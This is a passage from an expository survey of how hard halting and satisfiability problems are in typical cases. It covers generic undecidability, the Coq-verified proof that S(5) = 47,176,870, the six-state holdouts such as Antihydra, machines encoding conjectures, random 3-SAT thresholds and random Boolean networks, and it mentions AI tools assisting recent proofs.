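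The argument also fails on another common model, a tape that is infinite in both directions. The head still moves at random at first, but it has no edge to fall off. After about √n steps the machine starts to re-enter old states, and the coin-tossing comparison no longer holds because its next moves may depend on instructions it has already used. That leaves only the 13.5 per cent of programs with no instruction to halt as easy cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether their theorem holds for two-way tapes, and whether one can at least always decide a majority of cases.

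Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, still described the two-way question as open. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, partly answered it by showing that no algorithm decides halting on a generic set of normalized machines, whether the tape is one-way or two-way. In a normalized machine, the instructions at the beginning of the program may not refer to states with high numbers. Every Turing machine has a normalized equivalent, so this restriction does not limit what the machines can compute. Nobody seems to have published an answer for two-way machines without the restriction.

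### Copies with unused states

Renumbering states can matter this much because it changes how common the copies of a given machine are. Any machine with m states can be given extra states that it never enters, and the larger machine does the same thing. Without the numbering restriction, such copies make up a share 1/(4(n + 1))^(2m) of all n-state programs, because 2m instructions are fixed. That share tends to zero, but only as a power of n.

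This limits how good any decider can be, where a decider is a program that answers "halts", "never halts" or "unknown" and is never wrong. Suppose its "unknown" share shrank faster than every power of n. Then for each machine it would answer "halts" or "never halts" for some larger copy. Trying larger and larger copies would then determine whether any machine halts, which would solve the halting problem. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, state the general result that the halting problem is undecidable on every set whose share approaches 1 this quickly. The slow n^(−1/4) decline in Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure is consistent with this.

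If the copies of every program make up a fixed share of all longer programs, the same argument rules out an algorithm whose share of "unknown" answers shrinks to zero, even slowly. Rybalov (2024) generalises this technique, which he calls cloning, in *Generically undecidable and hard problems*.

### Languages in which hard cases don't vanish

It is surprisingly difficult to establish whether copies make up a fixed share of programs in real programming languages. In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) could not settle this for C++, but proved another way that hard cases persist there. The proof covers C++ programs without comments, paired with input files, and assumes unlimited memory. A pair's size is its total number of bytes. For every decider, there is a fixed positive share such that, at every large enough size, at least that share of pairs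 halt without the decider recognising it. The same is true of pairs that never halt.

The proof for halting pairs builds a program that defeats a given decider. The program reads its input file as a number x and computes the combined size of itself and the file. It then counts the pairs of that size that the decider recognises as halting. Finally, it runs all pairs of that size in parallel until x more than this count have halted, and then halts.

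Suppose x were the number of halting pairs that the decider misses. The program would then have to wait for every halting pair of that size to finish. If the program halts, it and its input are one of those pairs, so it would have to finish simulating itself before it could halt, which is impossible. If it never halts, fewer pairs halt than it was waiting for, which contradicts the assumption about x. So x cannot be the number of missed pairs. An input file of b bytes can hold any number below 256ᵇ, so the decider must miss at least 256ᵇ halting pairs.

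This guaranteed share may be extremely small. If the program that defeats the decider is 1,000 bytes long, the proof guarantees only that the decider misses about one pair in 10²⁴¹¹. The true share may be far larger, but Valmari's theorem alone doesn't show that anyone would meet a hard case by chance.

Bienvenu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for what they call optimal machines. These are programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows H and n can run all programs of at most n bits until H have halted, then find a string that none of them has produced. No program of at most n bits produces that string, so describing H must take nearly n bits.

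Suppose an algorithm gives a wrong answer, or none, for at most 2^(n−d) of these programs. Its answers then determine H to within about 2^(n−d), and about n − d more bits are enough to correct the count. This describes H in about n − d bits, plus the few needed to specify d, so d cannot exceed some constant. For large n, the algorithm therefore fails on at least a fixed positive share of programs. The same is true of algorithms that toss coins. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that the share of programs that halt does not converge as n grows.

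### Programs that stop quickly or never

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay (2008) assume a computable probability distribution, chosen in advance, over all possible running times. Any such distribution gives very long times a low probability, so a program that has run for long enough without halting will probably never halt. In Valmari's summary, the share of halting programs that run beyond time k + c is below 2^(−k), where c is a computable constant.

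Valmari observes that the bound holds simply because times beyond k + c have a total weight below 2^(−k). The bound therefore comes from the chosen distribution and gives no independent evidence about how long programs run. The result is different if every program of a given length counts equally. Suppose we run each program for a computable number of steps, which may depend on its length, and then guess that any program still running will never halt. This rule is an algorithm, so the theorem of Bienvenu and colleagues applies to it. On an optimal machine, a positive share of all programs will halt after the deadline, however late it is.

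### Syntax errors and the choice of encoding

Hamkins and Miasnikov themselves warn that "almost all" can depend on details that usually don't matter, such as whether one excludes C++ texts with syntax errors or treats them as programs that compute nothing. Far more texts have errors than not, so if they count as programs, almost every program is trivial, and a decider could settle almost every case by trying to compile the text.

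Valmari proved that the share of random texts that are valid C++ programs tends to zero, and calls such an effect "an anomaly stealing the result". Comments cause another anomaly because almost all sufficiently long C++ programs contain them, so Valmari excluded comments. However, the bound in that proof becomes informative only for programs longer than about 1.8 trillion bytes, so "almost all" may describe programs longer than anyone writes.

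One can also design a language to produce such an anomaly. Valmari imagines a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Any ordinary C++ program still works with enough spaces in front, so the language can compute everything that C++ can. But almost every text is a program that obviously halts, because its first half contains something other than spaces.

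*Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (Astor 2014) shows how general this trick is. If an algorithm can list infinitely many inputs, some computable renumbering of all inputs makes the listed ones generic. Any problem with such a list of easy cases therefore becomes easy on almost all inputs under a suitable encoding, although the encoding is usually highly artificial. Astor proposes calling a set of inputs negligible only if it stays negligible under every computable renumbering. By that standard, no algorithm decides the halting problem, or any property covered by Rice's theorem, on all but a negligible set of programs.

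## All five-state Turing machines: a complete analysis and where it stops

For a small, fixed number of states, it is possible to analyse every Turing machine, so there is no need to define a typical one. In 2024 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, finished doing this for five states, establishing which of about 16.7 trillion machines ever halt when started on a blank tape. These machines use two symbols, 0 and 1, and a tape that is infinite in both directions, so they can't halt by running off the end.

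The work answers a question that the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before it halts, starting on a tape of 0s. Machines that run forever are excluded. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

Anyone who knows S(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. A computable upper bound on S(n) would work just as well, so S also grows faster than any computable function. People can still prove individual values. Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107 in 1983, twenty years after Radó called the case "entirely hopeless".

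To show that S(5) is at least n, it is enough to find a five-state machine that halts after n steps. A competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced one that runs for 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that runs for 47,176,870. Showing that no machine beats this record is much harder, because it requires proving that every machine still running at that point will run forever. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof that S(5) = 47,176,870, written in the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

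### From 16.7 trillion machines to 181 million

The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. An entry can hold any of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions and five next states) or be empty, and the machine halts when it reaches an empty entry. That makes 21¹⁰, or 16,679,880,978,201, possible tables.

Many of these tables differ only in entries that the machine never uses, or in the names of its states. In the 1960s, Brady devised an enumeration that avoids both kinds of duplicate. It starts from an empty table and fills in an entry only when a run reaches it. The empty table halts at once because state A has no instruction for reading a 0. The computer fills in that entry in each possible way, runs the resulting machines, and does the same whenever one of them halts at another empty entry. A machine that never halts never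 reaches its remaining empty entries, so the computer doesn't need to fill them in.

Suppose the instruction for state A on a 0 is to write 0, move right and stay in state A. The head then moves right over blank cells forever. This one case settles all 21⁹ tables that contain the instruction, about 794 billion of them. The enumeration also labels states in the order the machine first visits them and always makes the first move go right, so that renamed and mirrored copies count once. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. The exact number could not be known beforehand, because the enumeration depends on which partly filled tables halt.

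### Detecting loops

Blanchard and colleagues passed each machine through a series of deciders, starting with one that looks for loops. This decider runs the machine for a set number of steps and records the state, the symbol read and the head's position at each step. If the machine hasn't halted by then, the decider checks whether the record contains the same sequence of states and symbols twice in a row.

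Such a repetition doesn't prove a loop, because a head moving right along a row of 1s may repeat one instruction a thousand times and then meet a 0. The decider accepts a repetition only in two situations. In the first, the head is in the same place at the start of both sequences, so the machine is repeating itself in place. In the second, the head is at its rightmost position so far at the start of both sequences, or at its leftmost position so far at the start of both. The cells beyond it are then blank both times, so the machine is repeating itself while moving along the tape.

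One of the paper's example machines drifts in this way. At one point it is in state D with its head at position 1, the furthest right it has been. Over the next eight steps it moves back as far as position −1, then right to a new furthest point at position 3, where it is in state D again. It leaves 0s at positions 1 and 2. In the next eight steps it reads only positions 1 to 4, which all hold 0s at the start, as positions −1 to 2 did eight steps earlier. The machine therefore repeats the same steps two cells further right, and continues to do so forever.

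With a limit of 130 steps, this decider settled about 175.3 million machines, or nearly 97 per cent. Of the machines that halt, 99.97 per cent did so within that limit. Both percentages are based on machines in the enumeration, some of which represent billions of full tables and others very few, so they would differ for tables drawn at random.

### Closed sets of tape patterns

About six million machines run forever without a loop that this decider could find. Another way to prove that a machine never halts is to find a set of configurations (each specifying the state, the head's position and the contents of the tape) that includes the starting configuration, includes the successor of every configuration in the set, and includes no configuration in which the machine halts. The machine can never leave such a set, so it never halts. The set may include configurations that the machine never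 reaches, which often makes the set much simpler to describe.

The decider that settled most of the six million machines describes each configuration by the part of the tape near the head. The following three-state machine shows how it works.

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
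| C | halt | write 1, move left, go to A |

Starting in state A on a blank tape, the machine builds a row of 1s and sweeps back and forth across it, adding a 1 at each end. Every sweep is longer than the last, so the machine never loops. It halts only if it reads a 0 in state C.

The decider keeps a list of windows, each showing the cell under the head and its two neighbours. The first is 0[A0]0, which means the machine is in state A reading a 0, with a 0 on each side. The machine writes a 1 and moves right into state B, so it now has a 1 on its left and reads a 0. The old window didn't include the cell now on the right, so the decider adds a window for each symbol it has recorded on that side. So far that is only 0, which gives 1[B0]0. The machine then writes a 1 and moves left into state C, which gives 0[C1]1.

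As the decider records new symbols on either side, it returns to earlier windows and adds the combinations that have become possible. After 11 windows, there is nothing more to add. The machine doesn't read a 0 in state C in any of them, so it never halts. This is because the machine always enters state B by moving right from a cell where it has just written a 1. When it then moves left into state C, it reads that 1.

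The list includes windows that never occur in a real run, such as 1[B0]1. They do no harm here, but if one of them led to a halt, the decider would have to return "unknown" even though the machine runs forever. Interval arithmetic fails in the same way when its ranges are too wide, and in both cases the remedy is to keep more detail. Wider windows can help, and so can recording in each cell the states in which the head last visited it. The decider settled about 5.1 million machines without these records and nearly 900,000 more with them.

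### Forty certificates and thirteen individual proofs

The table shows how many machines each method settled.

| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Running for a limited time and detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed sets of windows | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Closed sets with repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted automata | 17 | 0 |
| Running for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
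| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **133,005,895** | **48,379,894** |

The repeated-block method treats a long run of identical blocks, such as 01 01 01 01, as "01, at least three times", so a single description covers tapes of every length. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and accepts or rejects each string of symbols it reads, so it can define a set of tapes. It can't count without limit, and Blanchard and colleagues suspect that 17 of the machines need a set defined by counting. For these they used weighted automata, which keep a running total and so can check, for example, whether a row of 0s is followed by the same number of 1s.

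Some of these automata took weeks to find by what was essentially a brute-force search, but checking one is easy. The Coq proof therefore contains 40 automata as ready-made certificates and only verifies them.

No decider settled the last 13 machines. In 2003 the programmer Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, wrote a program that left 43 five-state machines unsettled. All 13 were either among those 43 or among machines that Georgiev said he had solved by hand. They came from a list of all possible tables, so nobody designed the algorithms they run. Skelet #1 eventually enters a loop that drifts along the tape, but the loop begins only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each repetition takes more than eight billion. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10²⁶ years to reach the loop. Skelet #10 runs two counters that use Fibonacci numbers instead of powers of two.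 Skelet #17 goes through a disguised Gray code, an ordering of binary numbers in which only one digit changes at a time, and the Coq proof that it never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

Earlier attempts were hard to check. Georgiev's program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and Brady had settled the last four-state machines by studying printouts of their runs until he was satisfied that none would stop. For five states, a contributor known as mxdys put both the enumeration and the deciders into Coq, so the proof also guarantees that no machine was left out. Checking the proof takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions.

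The proof covers only machines that start on a blank tape. It is still an open question whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, no algorithm can decide for every starting tape whether that machine halts, even if its behaviour on a blank tape is fully understood.

### Six states and Antihydra

The enumeration for six states has about 33 billion machines, roughly 180 times as many as for five. Computers can handle that number, and existing methods settle nearly all of them. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page on the researchers' own wiki, lists 608 holdouts as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once, or 1,303 counting them separately. Either count is fewer than one machine in 20 million, but S(6) will remain unknown until somebody settles every machine that might beat the record.

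AI has recently sped up the work on these holdouts. In July 2026 their number fell only from 1,094 to 1,064, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin. In September it fell from 964 on the 8th to 797 on the 30th, and the September issue of *TMBR* (2026) cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor. It fell by another 189 in October. Among machines with two states and five symbols, a contributor used the AI systems Aristotle and GPT-6 in late September to solve 21 of the 60 remaining holdouts.

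Running machines for longer won't settle the question. The current six-state record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Even if we knew S(6), we could never run a machine for that many steps, so the test of waiting S(n) steps works only in principle for six states. It was practical for five states because a modern computer can run 47 million steps quickly.

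Some of the holdouts also pose hard problems in number theory. The best known is Antihydra, which the researchers identified in June 2024. Analysing its table shows that it computes a sequence of whole numbers starting at 8. If a number x is even, the next one is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next one is (3x − 1)/2. The sequence begins

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, …

Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A counter can track this by starting at 0, going up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd number. The machine halts if the counter ever drops below 0. Eight of the 12 numbers above are even and four are odd, so after them the counter stands at 12.

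If each number were even or odd with equal chance, independently of the others, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. Let r be the chance that it ever falls one point below its present level. Half the time it does so at once. The other half, it first rises by 2 and then has to fall three points, which has a chance of r³. So

r = ½ + ½r³,

and the solution below 1 is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To fall below 0 from a height of h, the counter has to fall h + 1 points, which has a chance of r^(h+1). The exponent that Blanchard and colleagues use is 1,073,720,885, which corresponds to a counter of more than a billion. The chance that Antihydra ever halts then comes to about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵.

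This is not a proof, because the rule fixes every number in the sequence and nobody has shown that the even and odd numbers continue to behave like coin tosses. A long enough run of mostly odd numbers would make the machine halt, and the calculation doesn't rule one out. Some similar models have given a 100 per cent chance of halting for machines that researchers had already proved never halt. The rule also resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has managed to prove since the 1930s. According to that conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers x by 3x + 1 leads from any positive whole number to 1.

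The researchers call machines with such hard halting problems Cryptids, and they have found more than a dozen with six states. By this kind of argument, most of them either almost certainly halt or almost certainly run forever, but one has only an estimated 3/5 chance of running forever.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They say they are continuing a tradition of such predictions, and the earlier ones by Radó and Brady both failed. Their prediction has a better basis because they identify specific problems that any proof would have to solve. But AI has resolved many long-standing problems in mathematics since they wrote, so their prediction is not safe either.

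### Machines that encode mathematical statements

Researchers can build such hard cases on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first number that isn't such a sum, so it halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Such a machine exists with only 25 states, and any proof of the value of S(25) would have to settle whether it halts. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) does the same with 15 states for Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 contains the digit 2 when written in base three. Its machine repeatedly doubles a base-three number and halts if it finds a power of 2 above 256 without that digit.

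The method works for any statement that a single checkable counterexample would refute. It doesn't work directly for the twin prime conjecture, because no finite search could show that twin primes run out.

The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Although these zeros are complex numbers, the hypothesis is equivalent to several statements about whole numbers. One, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that the sum of the divisors of n is never more than H + e^H ln H, where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.32. A program can check each n in turn and halt if the inequality fails.

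In 2016 Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. BusyBeaverWiki lists two smaller ones from 2026, one with 120 states and a 95-state one from Google DeepMind in October. Running these machines for any length of time could only have shown that there was no counterexample yet. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in the proof assistant Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. All three machines therefore run forever.

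The proof decides the question without yet explaining much to people. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands it.

### Machines beyond standard set theory

Some machines never halt, but even the usual axioms of mathematics, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), can't prove it. For example, a machine can list every proof from the ZF axioms and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. This machine runs forever exactly if ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZF is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine never halts. Adding the axiom of choice, as mathematicians usually do, doesn't change which machines one can prove never halt.

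ZF therefore can't prove the value of S(n) if the machine has n states. If ZF could prove that S(n) = k, one could run the machine for k steps, see that it was still running and conclude that it never halts. This would prove, within ZF, that ZF is consistent. A stronger set of axioms may still settle the question, and mathematicians who believe that ZF is consistent also believe that the machine runs forever.

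In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit machine whose halting ZF can't settle. It had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known example had 432, and between 11 and 21 October 2026 four more machines reduced that to 215, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. ChatGPT helped find two of the four, and Vladimir Reshetnikov, who found the smallest, used Claude to formalise the result.

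ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the smallest n for which it can't prove the value of S(n) is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this n is at most 20.

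## Random logical formulas and Boolean networks: when analysis becomes hard

The amount of computation needed to analyse a logical formula varies enormously, even between formulas of the same size. For random 3-SAT, it depends largely on the ratio of the number of clauses m to the number of variables n. Each clause in a random formula contains three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability ½. As the ratio rises, formulas go from almost always having a solution (a setting of the variables that makes the formula true) to almost never having one.

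### Counting expected solutions

A clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values that its three variables can take, so any given setting satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. It satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. With 2ⁿ settings, the average number of solutions is therefore

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m,

and the chance that a formula has any solution can't exceed this average. If m/n is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, the average tends to zero as n grows, so almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

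In experiments, the change comes earlier, near a ratio of 4.27. The average number of solutions is misleading below 5.19 because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions dominate it. At a ratio of 4.5, formulas with 1,000 variables have about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, yet almost all of them have none.

The cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that nobody has fully justified, predicts that the satisfiability threshold for random 3-SAT is about 4.267 clauses per variable. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved with a Lean-checked argument that almost all large formulas at a ratio of 4.268 are unsatisfiable; earlier proofs had reached 4.4898. Proofs that almost all large formulas are satisfiable reach only 3.52.

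### Why the threshold doesn't drift

In 1999 Ehud Friedgut proved that the change is sharp, meaning that the share of satisfiable formulas falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a range of ratios that narrows as n grows. His proof left open the possibility that this range keeps moving as n grows. Gaia Carenini ruled this out in 2026 for every clause length. An OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards, and Gamarnik (2026) rewrote it for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*.

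The AI proof adds random clauses one at a time and counts the frozen variables, which have the same value in every remaining solution. A new clause removes the last solutions only if all three of its variables are frozen, each at the value that fails to satisfy the clause. If f of the n variables are frozen, the chance of this is (f/2n)³. Averaged over the process, f is at most on the order of the cube root of n, so the number of clauses a formula can take before it becomes unsatisfiable typically varies by at most about n^(5/6), which is small compared with n.

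The proof then splits the variables into two groups and confines each clause to one of them. This never makes a clause less likely to remove the last solutions. For example, if 20 per cent of the variables in one half are frozen and none in the other, a clause confined to a random half is four times as likely to remove them as one that draws from all the variables. The general result holds because the average of two cubes is at least the cube of the average. So the threshold for n₁ + n₂ variables is at least the lower of the thresholds for n₁ and n₂, apart from an error that shrinks as the numbers grow. The proof also shows that adding one variable can lower the threshold only by a similarly shrinking amount. Together, these two facts imply that the thresholds converge. The argument doesn't give their limit, so 4.267 is still a prediction for 3-SAT.

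### The peak at 4.3

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, ran a Davis–Putnam procedure on random formulas with different ratios of clauses to variables. The procedure sets one variable at a time, simplifies the formula after each, and backtracks when a clause fails. It took few steps at low ratios, the most at about 4.3, and fewer again at higher ratios. Formulas with low ratios have so many solutions that the search soon finds one, while at high ratios a few settings are enough to produce a contradiction. Near 4.3 there are few solutions or none, and the search has to go deep before a wrong choice leads to a contradiction.

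For unsatisfiable formulas, the work falls as the ratio rises past 4.3, but at any fixed ratio it still grows exponentially with n. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* mentions a suggestion, wrong for these formulas, that the peak reflects a critical phenomenon, like those in physics, that exists only near the threshold.

### Proving that there is no solution

A solution proves that a formula can be satisfied. To show that no solution exists, most solvers in effect build a resolution proof. Resolution combines two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation. For example, it derives (y OR z) from (x OR y) and (NOT x OR z), because x is either true or false. The proof ends when it derives an empty clause, which no setting can satisfy.

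Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and a fixed whole-number ratio of clauses to variables of 6 or more almost certainly need at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses in any resolution proof of unsatisfiability, for some ε above zero that depends on the ratio. Conflict-driven clause learning produces a resolution proof whenever it finds a formula unsatisfiable, so it cannot be fast on these formulas, however it chooses variables.

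*Random 3-CNF Formulas Are Hard for k-DNF Resolution* (Carenini, August 2026) extended such bounds to stronger systems whose lines can combine small ANDs, at every fixed ratio above 5.19. But a lower bound for one proof system doesn't rule out short proofs in another. In April 2026, *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* still listed the question as open for random formulas with short clauses in cutting planes, a system that reasons with linear inequalities.

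Like the deciders for Turing machines, a refutation algorithm may answer "unknown", but it must never reject a satisfiable formula. A strong refutation also proves that every setting of the variables violates at least some fixed share of the clauses. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) states Uriel Feige's 2002 hypothesis as the claim that no efficient algorithm can find strong refutations of random 3-SAT once the ratio of clauses to variables exceeds some large constant. For almost all of these formulas, every setting does violate such a share, so the difficulty lies entirely in proving it for the formula at hand.

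Known polynomial-time methods for strong refutation need about √n clauses per variable, where n is the number of variables. For a million variables, that is a thousand clauses per variable, ignoring constant factors. The main evidence that no much better method exists comes from sum-of-squares proofs, a powerful general method based on polynomials. When each clause only fixes whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true, polynomial-time sum-of-squares refutation needs roughly the same ratio. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) stresses that this doesn't rule out other polynomial-time algorithms.

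One reason for caution is that *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, October 2026) disproved the quantum version of Feige's hypothesis, in which clauses constrain quantum bits. Its algorithm runs on an ordinary computer and works at a constant ratio of clauses to variables. The algorithm gets past an obstacle that also exists in ordinary 3-SAT, but it relies on the fact that quantum constraints don't commute, meaning that their order matters. Ordinary clauses commute, so the result doesn't disprove Feige's original hypothesis.

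### Finding solutions that almost certainly exist

Below the threshold, a solution almost certainly exists, but knowing this may not help to find it. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) notes that the threshold proof gives no polynomial-time method for finding solutions across the whole satisfiable range. This gap is clearest for long clauses. With k variables per clause, solutions exist up to a clause-to-variable ratio of about 2ᵏ ln 2, while known fast algorithms work only up to around 2ᵏ (ln k)/k. For k = 20, ignoring smaller terms, these ratios are about 727,000 and 157,000. Broad families of algorithms provably fail near the lower ratio, but nobody has proved that every polynomial-time algorithm does.

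OpenAI's algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis offers no practical way around this difficulty. Dias and Lima (2026) extracted the constants from its proof in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. For random 3-SAT at the threshold, the proof guarantees an advantage over trying every setting only if the number of variables, n, takes more than 500 billion binary digits to write.

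### Why industrial formulas are easier

Solvers routinely solve formulas from hardware and software checking that have millions of variables, including unsatisfiable ones. The same solvers can fail on a random unsatisfiable formula with a thousand variables near the threshold. Size and ratio therefore can't explain the difference on their own. *Random SAT Instances à la Carte*, by Ansótegui and colleagues, generates random formulas that lie near the point where half are satisfiable but are meant to be reasonably easy and to resemble industrial ones.

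One explanation is that a few key variables control the rest. Suppose a circuit has 300 inputs and a million gates. Its formula has more than a million variables, but the 300 inputs determine all the others. Sometimes fixing far fewer variables is enough, because the formula that remains is of an easy type. Cook and Mitchell (1997) list two types that algorithms solve in linear time: formulas with two variables per clause, and Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one variable without a NOT.

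Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported in 2003 that 12 key variables were enough for a planning formula with nearly 7,000. Twelve variables have only 4,096 settings. But there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 7,000, so the existence of a small set doesn't explain how a solver picks the right ones to branch on. The circuit example has a similar weakness, since its 300 inputs still have 2³⁰⁰ settings.

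Another explanation is modular structure. Engineers build systems from components, so the variables of many industrial formulas fall into groups that share most of their clauses. A solver can then learn facts about one group without affecting the others. But modularity alone can't make a formula easy. A formula made by combining 1,000 random unsatisfiable formulas, each with its own 1,000 variables, has a million variables and is as modular as a formula can be, but a resolution proof still has to refute one of the parts, and each part is hard. The structure inside the modules matters too, and no simple measurement yet predicts reliably which industrial formulas will be easy.

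### Order and chaos in Kauffman's networks

Random Boolean networks change over time, unlike formulas, but have a similar adjustable parameter. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced them in 1969 as a model of genes that switch one another on and off. Each of n cells holds a 0 or a 1 and takes input from K cells chosen at random. A table with 2ᴷ entries, one for each combination of inputs, gives the cell's next value. Each entry is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The wiring and tables then stay fixed, and all cells update at once, as in a cellular automaton.

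To see whether a small disturbance spreads, run two copies of a large network that differ in one cell. On average, K other cells read that cell. Each of them now looks up a different entry of its table in the two copies, and two independent entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). After one step, the copies therefore differ in

2Kp(1 − p)

cells on average. If this number is below 1, differences tend to die out and the network is ordered. If it is above 1, they multiply and the network is chaotic. The boundary is 2Kp(1 − p) = 1, which for p = ½ means K = 2. More lopsided tables allow more inputs, so with p = 0.9 the boundary is at K ≈ 5.6.

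With K = 4 and p = ½, the number of differences at first doubles at each step. Later, several differences often reach the same cell, and the growth stops. If a share d of the cells differ, the share at the next step is ½(1 − (1 − d)⁴), and repeating this step brings the share to about 46 per cent. This calculation assumes that the tables are redrawn at every step. Real networks reuse the same tables, so it is an approximation that works best for large n.

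### The cost of fixed points and cycles

A fixed point is a state that the network never leaves. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete, even if no cell has more than two inputs. A formula can be translated into a network in which each variable has a cell that keeps its value, and other cells compute the formula gate by gate. One last cell keeps its value if the formula is true and flips if it is false. The network therefore has a fixed point if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

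A random network has exactly one fixed point on average, whatever K and p are. A state with j ones is fixed with probability pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and these probabilities add up to (p + 1 − p)ⁿ = 1 over all states. The order–chaos boundary doesn't affect this average, but it does affect how hard a fixed point is to find. Some tables are constant, so their cells take a known value after one step, which may make other cells constant too. With p = ½, one table in eight is constant for K = 2, but only one in 32,768 for K = 4. Deep in the ordered range, nearly all cells become constant in this way, leaving little to search. In the chaotic range, most of the network survives the simplification, so a solver has to deal with it as a whole.

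Cycles can be even harder to analyse. Small networks of this kind can simulate a computer with limited memory, so deciding whether one given state ever leads to another is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains NP and is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. Long cycles also occur in typical networks. In the extreme case where every cell depends on all n cells and p = ½, each state's successor is chosen at random from the 2ⁿ states. The reasoning used for repeated states in a random Turing machine then shows that the first repetition comes after about 2^(n/2) steps, which is roughly 10⁴⁵ for 300 cells.

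### Deep random logic

Running a Boolean network for many steps is like passing signals through many identical layers of logic. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink studied layered networks whose functions are drawn at random for each layer, with all possible functions equally likely. Each layer has k gates, and every gate reads all k values from the layer below. A single gate at the top gives the output.

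With k = 2 inputs per gate, there are 16 possible functions for each gate. If the top gate reads two gates that both read the inputs, there are 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose the three functions. The output is always true in 16.6 per cent of them and always false in another 16.6 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent each for a single gate. With two more layers, each of these shares rises to 31.2 per cent.

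This happens because a new layer at the bottom fills each place in the output's truth table with a randomly chosen entry from the old table. If the old table has three 1s and one 0, the new one is all 1s with probability (3/4)⁴, about 32 per cent. A table that becomes constant stays that way. Fink finds that, among non-constant functions, a function's probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify how many 1s its table has and where they are.

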